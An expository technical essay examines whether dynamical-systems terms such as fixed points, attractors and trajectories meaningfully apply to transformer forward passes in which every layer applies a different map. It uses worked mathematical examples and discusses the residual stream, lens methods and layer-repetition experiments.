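# Whether dynamical-systems concepts apply when every transformer layer is a different map

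## The forward pass as a sequence of maps

A transformer is a neural network that passes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. In a language model, the output of the last layer is used to compute a probability for every possible next token. A forward pass is one run through all the layers in order.

Many researchers describe the forward pass using terms from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time. They treat layers as time steps and describe the model's internal vectors as following trajectories and approaching attractors, which are states or sets of states that nearby states move toward. Mathematicians defined most of these terms for a single rule applied endlessly. But in most transformers, each layer has its own weights (the numbers learned in training), and there are few layers. Farid (2026) counts between 6 and about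 100 in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*. Some of the terms still apply under these conditions, some need new definitions, and some may not apply at all.

### What one layer does

Before the first layer, the model replaces each token with a vector, a list of *d* numbers. Every later operation adds something to these vectors. The running total, one vector per token, is the residual stream. Write $x_l$ for all the token vectors together as they enter layer $l$. The layer then computes

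$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l), \qquad l = 0, \dots, L-1.$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is what layer $l$ adds to the vectors $x$, with a subscript because each layer has its own weights. The layer map is the full update, including the original vectors, $F_l(x) = x + f_l(x)$.

One can also write the recursion as a sum, in which the final vectors equal the initial ones plus everything the layers added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream this way, as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The two forms are equivalent, but research on circuits uses the sum to ask which component contributed what, whereas the recursion makes it natural to ask where the state is heading.

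Each layer has two sublayers. Only one of them, attention, lets one token's vector affect another's. It has several heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes weights over the tokens it can draw on, and these weights sum to one. The head multiplies the source tokens' vectors by a learned matrix, averages the results using the weights, multiplies the average by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the receiving token's vector. In a typical language model, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

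The other sublayer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), handles each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Within a layer, all tokens go through the same MLP.

Normalization rescales a vector to a standard size. In the common "pre-norm" design it acts on the copy that enters a sublayer and leaves the stream itself alone. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, write such a block, in slightly different letters, as

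$$(\mathrm{id} + \mathrm{MLP} \circ \mathrm{Norm}) \circ (\mathrm{id} + \mathrm{Att} \circ \mathrm{Norm}),$$

where id leaves its input unchanged. Read from right to left: normalize, apply attention, add; then normalize again, apply the MLP, add. So the single term $f_l$ bundles two additions, and the MLP's depends on what attention has just contributed. Normalization also has a side effect that matters for any claim about convergence. If all the vectors in the stream doubled in length, the next attention sublayer would add almost exactly what it added before, and its relative effect would halve. The directions of the vectors can therefore settle down over depth merely because the vectors grow longer.

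A dynamical description has to fix what counts as the state. The state must contain everything one needs to compute the next state, and a single token's vector does not. Take "bank" as the third token of "the river bank" and of "the savings bank". It enters the first layer as the same vector both times and leaves as two different vectors, because attention has mixed in "river" in one case and "savings" in the other. No function of that one vector could produce both results. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, accordingly define the state as the full sequence of token vectors. Their test model, Pythia-410M, has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, so for a ten-token prompt the state is a point in a space of 10,240 dimensions. Researchers often plot the path of one token through the layers. Such a plot is a projection of the larger motion,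 and two paths can meet in it while the full states stay far apart. (The first token is a small exception. It can attend only to itself, so its vector evolves independently of the others.)

### Fixed rules and changing rules

*Dynamical system definition*, a Math Insight reference page from the University of Minnesota, defines a dynamical system in the textbook way, as a set of possible states, a set of times, and a fixed rule that gives the state at any later time from the starting state. When time moves in whole steps, this amounts to applying one map repeatedly, $x_{k+1} = g(x_k)$. A transformer has states and steps, but the requirement of a fixed rule is a problem because each layer is a different map.

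A system is autonomous if its map is the same at every step and non-autonomous if the map depends on the step, $x_{k+1} = F_k(x_k)$. A transformer with unshared weights is non-autonomous. As Pötzsche (2011) explains in *Bifurcations in Nonautonomous Dynamical Systems*, the behaviour of an autonomous system depends only on how long it has been running, while that of a non-autonomous system also depends on when it started. In a transformer, three steps from layer 2 apply $F_4 \circ F_3 \circ F_2$, while three steps from layer 20 apply $F_{22} \circ F_{21} \circ F_{20}$, and the architecture imposes no relation between the two compositions.

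Pötzsche lists three problems with the classical theory when the rule changes: the notion of an invariant set needs loosening, eigenvalues no longer give meaningful information about stability, and resting points generically do not exist. Non-autonomous systems have their own theory, with replacements for the missing concepts, but when a term is borrowed from the autonomous theory, the theorems about it may not hold.

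Including the layer number in the state restores a fixed rule, which sends $(l, x)$ to $(l+1, F_l(x))$. This construction is valid, but the enlarged system has no fixed point because the layer number increases at every step.

### Depth and generation

A language model writes text one token at a time. It runs the whole stack on the text so far, picks a next token using the resulting probabilities, appends that token, and runs the whole stack again. Along this generation axis the rule does repeat, since the weights that produce the hundredth token are the ones that produced the first. Along the depth axis, from layer to layer within one forward pass, the rule changes at each step. (Looped models, which apply one block of layers several times in a pass, are the exception.)

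Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call the two kinds of path vertical and horizontal. A vertical trajectory follows one token's vector up through the layers, and they note that its map is non-autonomous. A horizontal trajectory stays at one layer and follows the newest token from one generation step to the next. Farid adds training as a third "clock". Amo Alonso and Pavone distinguish four axes: the layers, the generation steps, the input tokens, and the exchanges between a deployed model and its surroundings.

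Readers can easily mistake a result about one axis for a result about the other. Jaca and colleagues report signatures of chaos in language models, including strong sensitivity to small changes in the starting point. Their measurements of divergence, recurrence and dimension all concern the horizontal trajectory. For the vertical trajectory, they analyse how the separate parts of a layer amplify or damp a perturbation. A reader told only that language models are chaotic might well think the state changes unpredictably from layer to layer, but the horizontal measurements are not direct evidence of that.

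Generation also departs from a textbook dynamical system. In Farid's formulation the state is the entire text so far, which gains one token per step, so the process can never return to an earlier state. A repetition loop, in which a model writes the same phrase endlessly, is periodic only if one looks at just the most recent tokens. Jaca and colleagues avoid this growth by dropping the oldest vector at each step, which keeps the window a constant size. The choice of the next token is also usually random. Still, the long-run concepts apply much better to a rule that repeats for thousands of steps than to a few dozen different layers.

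### Where the vocabulary came from

Sussillo and Barak's *Opening the Black Box* (2012) did much to establish the practice of looking for fixed points inside trained networks. They studied recurrent networks, which update one state by the same equation, $\dot{x} = F(x)$, for as long as they run. To find states where the motion stops or nearly stops, they minimize $q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}|F(x)|^2$, which is zero exactly at the fixed points, from many starting states. At each point they find, they compute the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that shows in which directions a small displacement shrinks or grows.

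One of Sussillo and Barak's networks, with 1,000 units, had to store three bits that brief input pulses set to +1 or −1. Starting from 600 states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Of the other 18, 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. Nearby states move away from such a saddle along that direction and toward it along all others. When Sussillo and Barak gradually strengthened an input pulse, the network's path passed closer and closer to a saddle until the state switched to a different memory.

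This explanation of how the network remembers uses both of the assumptions that a transformer breaks. A bit stays stored because the same rule keeps pushing the state back to the same place, however long one waits. But even in a recurrent network, the rule can change when the input changes. For a second task, generating sine waves of different frequencies, Sussillo and Barak held the input constant and found fixed points that existed only for that input value. In a transformer, the layer number acts as the changing input, and nothing holds it constant in ordinary operation.

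The comparison of layers with moments in time comes from work on residual networks, which preceded transformers and used the same kind of addition, $z_{l+1} = z_l + F(z_l, W_l)$, where $W_l$ is the weights of layer $l$. The mathematician Weinan E (2017), in *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems*, interpreted this update as a forward Euler step, the simplest numerical approximation to a differential equation, here $dz/dt = F(z, W(t))$. Each step moves the state a short way in the direction the equation gives, then recomputes the direction.

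Sources differ on who first had the idea. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) credits Ruthotto and Haber, Farid credits them, E and others, and E points to mentions from the 1980s.

In E's version, the rule depends on time from the outset because the weights do. The time span is finite and chosen in advance, and the object of interest is the map from its start to its end. E writes that the concern is "not the dynamical system itself, but rather the representation of the data". The proposal does not require an attractor. Long-run behaviour comes up mainly as a problem, because states that explode or become chaotic may account for some of the difficulty of training deep networks.

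Work on transformers tends to draw on both traditions at once. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) takes inspiration from neuroscience, treats the residual stream as a system that evolves across layers, and reports "attractor-like dynamics in the lower layers". It is unclear how much the suffix "-like" weakens the claim.

### What the recent papers concede

Farid's abstract opens with "Language models are dynamical systems", but the paper also discusses where the analogies are weak. Farid writes that, on the depth axis, finite-time versions must replace asymptotic notions such as attractors and Lyapunov exponents (long-run rates at which small differences grow or shrink). The paper tabulates fifteen concepts from nonlinear dynamics against the three clocks. Farid found no depth-axis studies for six of the fifteen concepts, including periodic orbits and phase transitions.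 Most of the existing depth-axis results concern untrained networks and models with simplified attention, so coverage is thinnest for the trained models people use.

In textbooks, the basin of an attractor is the set of starting states that eventually converge to it. Nishikawa and colleagues instead use "basin" for a set of states that lead to the same output, or roughly the same output probabilities, under a chosen measure and tolerance. They call this notion "operational and finite-horizon" and rightly say that it does not imply that the state has converged. Any deterministic function divides its inputs into groups with the same output, so such regions exist in every network, including one whose layers drive neighbouring states apart. Finding one is therefore no evidence of attraction. The evidence would have to come from how states move inside the region.

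Everyone in this debate agrees on how a transformer is built, but it remains unclear how much dynamical-systems terms still mean when applied to one. The answer depends on several conditions, and a model can meet some of them and fail others.

One requirement is a shared space, because calling a state fixed means comparing vectors at different depths. The layer update uses addition, so all the $x_l$ have the same shape and can be compared arithmetically. In the plain deep networks that E describes, the number of dimensions can change from step to step, and then $x = F(x)$ would not make sense. Having the same shape does not guarantee that a given direction has the same meaning at layer 3 as at layer 30.

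When layers do not share weights, the forward pass has no repeated rule. Non-autonomous dynamical systems theory covers this case. It replaces the fixed point with a trajectory or set that follows the changing rule and that other trajectories approach.

That theory is of limited use here because it also requires unlimited time. *Numerical Dynamics of Integrodifference Equations* (2022) defines a pullback attractor, a moving set that states approach as their starting time recedes into the past, only for time ranges with no earliest step. Forward attraction, the approach to a moving set as time goes on, requires a range with no last step. A transformer has a first and a last layer, so it meets neither condition. One could invent further layers at either end, but the existence and location of an attractor could then depend on which layers were invented.

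Smoothness in depth matters for describing a transformer as a flow, the continuous motion that a differential equation generates. *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026) explains that the comparison involves multiplying the attention and MLP additions by a step size $h$ and letting $h$ shrink towards zero; the ordinary layer is the case $h = 1$. It also requires choosing functions that define the layer maps at every depth and stay the same as $h$ changes. A trained model supplies these functions only at its own $L$ layers. Infinitely many smooth curves pass through any finite list of points, so being able to draw one through the layers shows little. One can, however, test whether neighbouring layers are similar enough, and their additions small enough, for the differential equation to approximate what the model computes.

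## Whether successive layers share one state space

Identical vectors after layers 5 and 6 show that the model's state did not move during layer 6 only if their numbers mean the same thing at both depths. If the two layers used different coordinates, the same numbers could describe different states, just as 20 degrees Celsius and 20 degrees Fahrenheit are different temperatures. Any claim about movement over depth therefore needs a way to match one layer's coordinates with the next layer's.

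### The relabelling argument

If the coordinates may differ from layer to layer, one can choose them so that nothing ever moves. Assume that every layer map $F_l$ is invertible, so that a layer's output determines its input. Let

$$h_l = F_{l-1} \circ \dots \circ F_0, \qquad h_0 = \mathrm{id},$$

be the map that carries the initial state to the state entering layer $l$. Now describe that state by the coordinates $y_l = h_l^{-1}(x_l)$. Since $x_l = h_l(x_0)$, the new description is $y_l = x_0$ at every depth. And since $h_{l+1} = F_l \circ h_l$, the layer map in the new coordinates is

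$$h_{l+1}^{-1} \circ F_l \circ h_l = \mathrm{id}.$$

Every layer is now the identity, so every state is a fixed point. The model still produces the same output because the final step, which computes token probabilities, now applies $h_L$ first and so does all the computation that the layers did before.

A single number shows the trick. If each layer halves the state, it goes 8, 4, 2, 1. Measured in units that also halve at each layer, it goes 8, 8, 8, 8. One can create an attractor just as easily. With $y_l = 2^{-l} h_l^{-1}(x_l)$, each layer halves every state and all states approach zero, whatever the model computes. (If a layer is not invertible and sends two states to the same place, no relabelling can separate them again. Exact mergers are therefore facts about the model, while approach and rest depend on the coordinates.)

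Even eigenvalues depend on how one layer's coordinates are matched to the next layer's. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) fits a matrix $A$ to the step from one layer to the next and calls its eigenvalues a "coordinate-free" property of the transformer. This is true provided the same change of basis $Q$ applies before and after the layer, since $QAQ^{-1}$ has the same eigenvalues as $A$. If the two changes of basis differ, the matrix becomes $Q_{l+1}AQ_l^{-1}$, and when $A$ is invertible, they can be chosen to give this matrix any nonzero eigenvalues.

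The theory of non-autonomous systems limits the choice of coordinates at each step by requiring the coordinate changes and their inverses to stay bounded for all time. Without that condition, as *Nonautonomous Linear Systems* (2026) explains, any linear system would count as similar to any other. But any finite list of invertible matrices is bounded, and so are their inverses, so the condition restricts coordinate changes only over infinite time. For a model with 32 layers, it rules out no invertible change of coordinates.

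### What the skip connection fixes

The reply to this argument starts from the layer update, $x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$. The first term is the skip connection, which carries the old vector forward unchanged. Addition works coordinate by coordinate, so the architecture itself pairs each coordinate before the layer with one after it. To see how much this fixes, change coordinates by an invertible matrix $Q_l$ at each depth, $y_l = Q_l x_l$. The update becomes

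$$y_{l+1} = Q_{l+1}Q_l^{-1}\, y_l + Q_{l+1} f_l(Q_l^{-1} y_l).$$

The first term equals $y_l$ only if $Q_{l+1} = Q_l$, so keeping the plain skip connection requires using the same matrix at every layer. A single invertible matrix cannot make a changing state constant, because $Qx_{l+1} = Qx_l$ only when $x_{l+1} = x_l$.

Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that one could rotate it, along with all the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behavior. *ARO* (2026) specifies that the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix must share the same rotation. Such a rotation preserves every length, distance and angle, so it does not affect claims about movement.

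Research on circuits also relies on layers sharing one space. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one to measure how much the later layer picks up from the earlier. These "virtual weights" would be meaningless if the first layer wrote to a different space from the one the second reads.

However, the matching of coordinates between layers is a property of the network as built, not of the function it computes. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) shows this with a relabelling of Qwen3.5-9B that doubles the residual stream from layer 20 onward and adjusts the weights to compensate. No output score changed by more than 0.000014, which is rounding error. Yet the average diagonal entry of the Jacobian from layer 19 to the end of the network, a measure of how strongly the network amplifies small changes, doubled, while the one from layer 20 stayed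 the same. The relabelled network needs a multiplier on its skip path that the original architecture does not have, which is a good reason to prefer the original coordinates when describing how a particular network reaches its output.

Plain skip connections give a reason to match the state spaces of successive layers, but not every architecture has them. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) mentions newer designs that replace them with a learned combination of earlier outputs, or with several parallel streams that the model mixes. Matching the state spaces in those designs would need a separate argument.

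Measurements on a trained model with ordinary skip connections support matching each coordinate at one layer with the same coordinate at the next. Fernando and Guitchounts ran 1,000 text samples through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the last token's vector before every attention and MLP sublayer, which gave 64 recordings of 4,096 numbers per sample. They then correlated each coordinate's values at one recording point with its values at the next. The correlations were above 0.8 from the earliest layers and rose with depth. If each layer used coordinates unrelated to the previous layer's, the correlations would be close to zero.

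Fernando and Guitchounts call this continuity unexpected in a space with no privileged basis. But the missing basis only permits a rotation common to all layers, and after such a rotation each vector is still the previous one plus an addition. High correlations then follow whenever the additions are moderate. If a sublayer adds something uncorrelated with a unit's current value, and the addition has $q$ times the variance of that value, the correlation is $1/\sqrt{1+q}$. It stays above 0.8 until $q$ reaches 0.56. So the result mainly shows that no sublayer overwrites most of the stream. Small changes can also accumulate: if the additions were independent, 63 steps with a correlation of 0.95 each would leave a correlation of only 0.04 between the first recording and the last. (The perturbation experiment in the same paper, which moves states off their usual path, also depends on the matching.)

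### Normalization inside each layer

In the pre-norm design, each sublayer also multiplies each coordinate of its normalized copy by its own learned number, the gain. The gains differ between layers, so a coordinate that strongly affects one sublayer may barely affect the next.

Srivastava and Kanan examined 16 trained language models from nine families and found that the gains before the MLPs grow systematically with depth, and that the vector of gains also turns. In Llama-2 7B, the successive gain vectors trace an arc of about 143 degrees in a two-dimensional projection. About 99% of the dimensions share the same pattern of growth, and the turning comes from the remaining 1%.

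This does not undo the matching, because the gains never multiply the stream itself. One can absorb each gain into the weights that follow it, as part of $f_l$. But the gains do make distance in the stream an imperfect guide to how differently the following layers will respond to two states. Two states that differ only in a coordinate with a tiny gain may be far apart in the stream and still be nearly identical inputs to that sublayer. The next sublayer, with a larger gain there, may respond to them quite differently.

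The older post-norm design normalizes the residual stream after each addition, so the skip connection does not pass the old vector through unchanged. Coordinates therefore match across layers only up to a rescaling.

### Lenses that need a translator

If the layers share coordinates, the model's output step might also work on intermediate vectors. The logit lens, introduced by the blogger nostalgebraist in 2020, applies the final normalization and output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this works reasonably well for GPT-2 but poorly for several other models. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often just the input token in more than half of the layers.

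Their tuned lens gives each layer a translator, a learned matrix $A_l$ and a learned vector $b_l$:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(A_l x_l + b_l),$$

where $W_U$ is the model's own output matrix. Belrose and colleagues started each translator at the identity and trained it to reproduce the model's final probabilities. The resulting predictions were much better than the logit lens's. A translator trained for one layer usually also worked on nearby layers, with only a modest loss. Belrose and colleagues describe the translators as converting from the basis of one layer to the basis that the final layer expects, which suggests that the layers do not share coordinates after all.

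An early layer would need a translator even if all layers shared one state space, because the later layers have yet to change the stream. Suppose the rest of the network adds $Mx$ to the stream's current state $x$, for some matrix $M$. The ideal translator is then $I + M$, even though the skip connection matches the coordinates perfectly. Here $M$ is only the remaining computation. A trained translator may combine such computation with a difference in how layers represent things, and we can't distinguish the two by how well it predicts.

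Later work gives some support to the computational reading. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which replaces the trained matrix with the average Jacobian from a given layer to the last over a thousand prompts. The logit lens is the special case in which this matrix is the identity. In tests that mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two lenses agreed closely in the last several layers and diverged earlier. On prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to show the final answer where the Jacobian lens showed the intermediate step. This would be expected if the tuned lens's translators had learned to do part of the later computation.

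Even within a shared space, the direction that represents a concept can change from layer to layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) argues that each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and that only the last layers must agree with the output matrix. This is compatible with the skip connection matching the layers' spaces, because a layer can cancel what an earlier one wrote and write it again along a different direction. If no layer does so, the original contribution keeps its direction.

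As the relabelling argument implies, the same measurements can be described as a change in the basis or as a change in the states. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes the basis of the residual stream as moving with depth, and cites work that splits each transition between layers into a rigid rotation and a remainder. In the coordinates that the skip connection supplies, the basis is fixed and the states rotate.

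Across many layers, no single linear translator works well for all prompts. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, applied the Jacobian lens to Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers with unshared weights. Across 39 layers, the translated state gave the model's top prediction only 2% of the time. Over that many layers, the effect of a small change depends on the prompt, so averaging cancels most of it. A few directions survive the averaging. For a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the lens still recovered "Italy" across the same 39 layers, though the word is not in the prompt.

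Simple rescaling does not explain all the failures of the logit lens. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied 14 cases in Llama, Gemma and Mistral models where adding a vector to the residual stream made the model perform a task, although the logit lens could not decode the right answers at any layer. Translators that rescale and shift each coordinate separately made the answers readable in only one case. Nadaf takes this to rule out a difference in the layers' "representational dialect", but such translators cannot represent a rotation, so the layers could still differ by one.

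### Direction and position

With the coordinates matched, "the state stopped moving" can still mean two things: that the vector's position has settled, or only its direction.

The difference matters because the vectors grow. Dhor and Chen found that they lengthened by a factor of 4.3 across the layers they analysed in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) attributes the growth to addition itself. Adding a vector at right angles to the stream makes it longer, and adding one that points partly the same way makes it longer still. Only vectors that point far enough backwards would prevent growth. The growth is not evidence against the skip connection's matching, because comparing lengths at different depths already assumes that matching.

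If two states start at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and every layer adds (0, 1) to both, then after $n$ layers they are at (1, $n$) and (−1, $n$). The distance between them is always 2, while their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, is $(n^2-1)/(n^2+1)$.

| Layers | Distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.923 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.998 |

The two directions converge and the positions do not. Each state also seems to settle when one looks only at its direction. It moves one full unit in the thirtieth layer, as in every other, but turns by less than a tenth of a degree. (Looped models that do not add the input back in at each pass can appear to converge for the same reason.)

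Fernando and Guitchounts found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine similarity between successive vectors rises with depth, but the distance the state moves per step also increases, most steeply in the last third of the model. The rising similarity therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the state is settling.

The output depends almost entirely on the direction of the stream's final vector. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) describes how the model adds up all the contributions to the stream, normalizes the total and multiplies it by the output matrix. The usual normalization, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so doubling the final vector leaves the prediction practically unchanged.

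Two nearly parallel states can still lead to different predictions. After normalization, the first coordinates of the two states in the example are about 0.047 and −0.047. A token whose row in the output matrix is (100, 0) gets a score of 4.7 from one state and −4.7 from the other. The cosine similarity of 0.998 mostly reflects the large component that the states share. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that in real models, too, a few coordinates with very large values can dominate a vector's length while staying roughly constant across inputs. Subtracting the average state before measuring the angle removes such a shared component. In the example, the average is (0, 30), and after subtracting it the cosine similarity is −1 again.

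Before the last layer, a vector's length matters as well as its direction. A sublayer's output hardly depends on the length of its input, so adding it turns a short vector more than a long one. For example, adding (1, 0) turns (0, 1) by 45 degrees and (0, 10) by about 6. The directions at one layer therefore do not determine the directions at the next, so directions alone cannot serve as the state of the system.

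## Fixed points when the map changes at every layer

When a system applies one map $g$ at every step, a fixed point is a state $x^*$ with $g(x^*) = x^*$. *Residual Networks* (2018) gives the usual definition of its stability: for every distance $\varepsilon$ there is a distance $\delta$ such that a trajectory starting within $\delta$ of $x^*$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of it at all later steps. A system that reaches $x^*$ stays there, because every step applies the same map. In a transformer with unshared weights, each layer applies a different map, so one layer can leave a state unchanged and the next can change it, which makes the term "fixed point" ambiguous.

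### One layer, all layers, or one trajectory

A per-layer fixed point is a state that one layer leaves unchanged, $F_l(x) = x$, or equivalently $f_l(x) = 0$. Since $f_l$ is the sum of the attention and MLP additions, it is zero whenever they cancel, even if neither is zero. For $n$ tokens with $d$ numbers each, $f_l(x) = 0$ is a system of $nd$ equations in $nd$ unknowns, so a layer can have isolated fixed points. It may also have none, for example if it adds the same nonzero vector to every state.

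A common fixed point is a state that every layer leaves unchanged, so it must satisfy $L$ times as many equations as a fixed point of a single layer, with the same unknowns. For a ten-token prompt in Pythia-410M, that makes 245,760 equations in 10,240 unknowns, and no state will satisfy them all unless the weights have special structure. In models without bias terms, such as Llama, the all-zero state is a common fixed point by construction. Normalization and every matrix map zero to zero, so no layer adds anything. But no prompt starts there, and because normalization scales small vectors up, a state slightly away from zero generally receives a large addition and moves farther away.

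People also say that a trajectory has reached a fixed point when it has only stopped moving for one prompt, for example when the state entering layer 21 equals the state entering layer 20. That state is a fixed point of layer 20, but layer 21 may still move it. Nor does the stop show what happens to neighbouring states. If a layer added nothing to any input, every state would be a fixed point, but none would attract its neighbours. A small update can therefore come from an attracting state or from a layer that barely changes any input. To distinguish these cases, one has to displace the state and check whether the displacement shrinks.

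### A system that never goes to its fixed points

Even when every map has a stable fixed point, the trajectories may go somewhere else. Take the rule

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + (-1)^t.$$

At even steps the map is $0.5x + 1$, with fixed point $+2$. At odd steps it is $0.5x - 1$, with fixed point $-2$. Each map halves the distance to its own fixed point, so either map, repeated alone, would bring every state there. Here is what happens when they alternate, starting from 2:

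| Step $t$ | State $x_t$ | Fixed point of the map about to act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | +2 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | +2 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | −0.5 | +2 |
| 5 | 0.75 | −2 |
| 6 | −0.625 | +2 |
| 7 | 0.6875 | −2 |

The first step leaves the state at 2, so someone who saw only that step might think the state had come to rest. The state then moves away from 2 and approaches an alternation between $-2/3$ and $+2/3$.

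To find these values, try a solution of the form $x_t = c(-1)^t$. Substituting it gives $-c = 0.5c + 1$, so $c = -2/3$. For any other starting point, let $e_t$ be the gap between the trajectory and this solution. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $e_{t+1} = 0.5\,e_t$, so the gap halves at each step and every trajectory ends up in the same alternation. (A theorem in Huynh and Kalkan (2022), in *Pullback and forward attractors of contractive difference equations*, guarantees such a solution for a broad class of periodic rules that contract over each period.)

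The state is near $-2/3$ whenever the map with fixed point $+2$ is about to act, and near $+2/3$ whenever the map with fixed point $-2$ is about to act. The maps change too quickly for the state to reach either fixed point. An analyst could therefore find both fixed points and show that both are stable, yet still predict the wrong sign for the state entering each layer.

Per-layer fixed points are a better guide to the state when they move slowly. Suppose each map multiplies the state's distance to its fixed point by $a$, with $a$ between 0 and 1, and the fixed point moves a distance $v$ in the same direction at each layer. The state then settles $v/(1-a)$ behind the fixed point of the map about to act. This lag is the distance the fixed point moves in two layers if $a = 0.5$, but in twenty layers if $a = 0.95$, which is most of the depth of a 24-layer model.

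### Rewriting the rule so that it stays the same

One can try to recover ordinary fixed points by redefining the system so that its rule is the same at every layer. There are several ways to do this, and each changes what a fixed point is.

Adding the layer number to the state rules out fixed points, because that number changes at every step. In the alternating example, it is enough to record whether the step is even or odd. The enlarged state then cycles between (even, $-2/3$) and (odd, $+2/3$), which is an ordinary periodic orbit of an autonomous system. A transformer's weights do not repeat in this way. Stopping the counter after the last layer and declaring that nothing changes from then on would create fixed points, but every possible final state of any network would then be one.

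Another rewriting, which Huynh and Kalkan use in their proof, takes the entire trajectory as the state. They define a map on sequences that sends $u$ to the sequence whose entry at time $t$ is $H_{t-1}(u_{t-1})$, where $H_t$ is the rule at step $t$. A sequence is a fixed point of this map exactly when it obeys the changing rule at every step. This is useful over infinite time, where it identifies one special solution. For a transformer, one would have to hold the first entry at the prompt's initial state. Then, again for every network, the only fixed point would be the ordinary forward pass on that prompt, and any guessed sequence would reach it after at most $L+1$ applications.

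Because the layers share an architecture, one can also treat the weights as an input and write every layer as $x_{l+1} = G(x_l, W_l)$ with the same $G$, much as E's differential equation takes the weights as a function of time. A fixed point of $G$ is then defined only for a constant $W$, but $W$ changes at every layer in a forward pass.

Dhor and Chen use attention as the input instead. They follow one token's vector and write

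$$x_{l+1} = x_l + u_l + m(x_l + u_l),$$

where $u_l$ is what attention adds and $m$ normalizes its argument and applies the MLP. In this formula $m$ has no layer number, although the paper's own layer equations have a different MLP at each layer. The rewriting therefore accounts for the influence of other tokens but not for the changing MLP weights, and a matrix fitted to steps at several depths would describe an average of different maps. Nor is $u_l$ independent of the state, because the token's own vector helps to determine its attention weights. Dhor and Chen also assume one distribution of states for all depths, while acknowledging that in practice the distribution differs from layer to layer because the vectors grow.

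Finally, one can treat the whole stack as a single map from $x_0$ to $x_L$. A fixed point is then a state for which all the layers' additions sum to zero. The state may still move a great deal inside the stack. In the alternating example, two steps starting from an even one amount to the map $0.25x - 0.5$. Its fixed point is $-2/3$, but the state visits $+2/3$ on the way. (When a model really does loop a block, as *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) proves, a fixed point of the block gives each layer in it a state that recurs on every pass.)

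An ordinary transformer never feeds its final vectors back into its first layer, because only the chosen token is passed back during generation. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried something close to direct feedback. They ran all 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base twice, each time moving the state halfway towards the stack's output. The average score on 16 benchmarks fell by 27.73 percentage points, to 27.81%. The later layers produce states that the early layers cannot use as input, so we can learn little about how the model works from the fixed points of the whole-stack map, if it has any.

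### Why freezing the input works for recurrent networks

A recurrent network computes $h_{t+1} = g(h_t, u_t)$, where $h_t$ is its state and $u_t$ is the input at step $t$. Sussillo and Barak held the input constant, which gives an autonomous map whose fixed points one can search for.

The network follows the frozen map for as long as its input stays constant, which an experimenter can arrange. In the three-bit memory task, the input is already constant between pulses. Because the weights are shared, a small change in the input changes the map only slightly, so one can follow a fixed point as the input varies and see where it disappears.

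When layers don't share weights, one has to freeze the weights to look for fixed points. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) reports 202 million weights per layer in Llama 2 7B. A forward pass goes through 32 layers, using each layer's weights for a single step. Freezing the weights at layer 16 means running that layer repeatedly, which the model was not trained to do. One could minimize $|f_{16}(x)|^2$, as Sussillo and Barak minimized the speed of their network, and find exact fixed points of layer 16. But the model takes only one step under that layer's map, so it has no time to settle near them. In a recurrent network, the maps for neighbouring inputs are small variations of each other, but one cannot assume the same of the maps of neighbouring layers.

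If the layers shared weights, they would all apply the same map. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, cite earlier work showing that a deep residual network with shared weights is equivalent to a shallow recurrent one. In an ordinary transformer, researchers can still freeze one layer and apply it repeatedly to test how closely its behaviour resembles what the model normally does.

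### Repeating one layer in place of its neighbours

Sun and colleagues ran this experiment on Llama 2 7B, which has $T = 32$ layers. They kept the layers at each end of the stack and gave all the layers between them the weights of layer 16, at the centre, without retraining the model. If the replacement starts at layer $N$, the centre layer runs $T - 2N + 1$ times in a row, for example 13 times when $N = 10$. They tested the model on five benchmarks covering science questions, common sense, arithmetic and word prediction, rescaled each score so that guessing gave 0 and the full model gave 1, and took the median.

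The score fell quickly to chance as Sun and colleagues replaced more layers. This did more damage than any other rearrangement they tried, including running the middle layers in reverse or random order. The same was true of BERT-Large, a 24-layer model of a different type.

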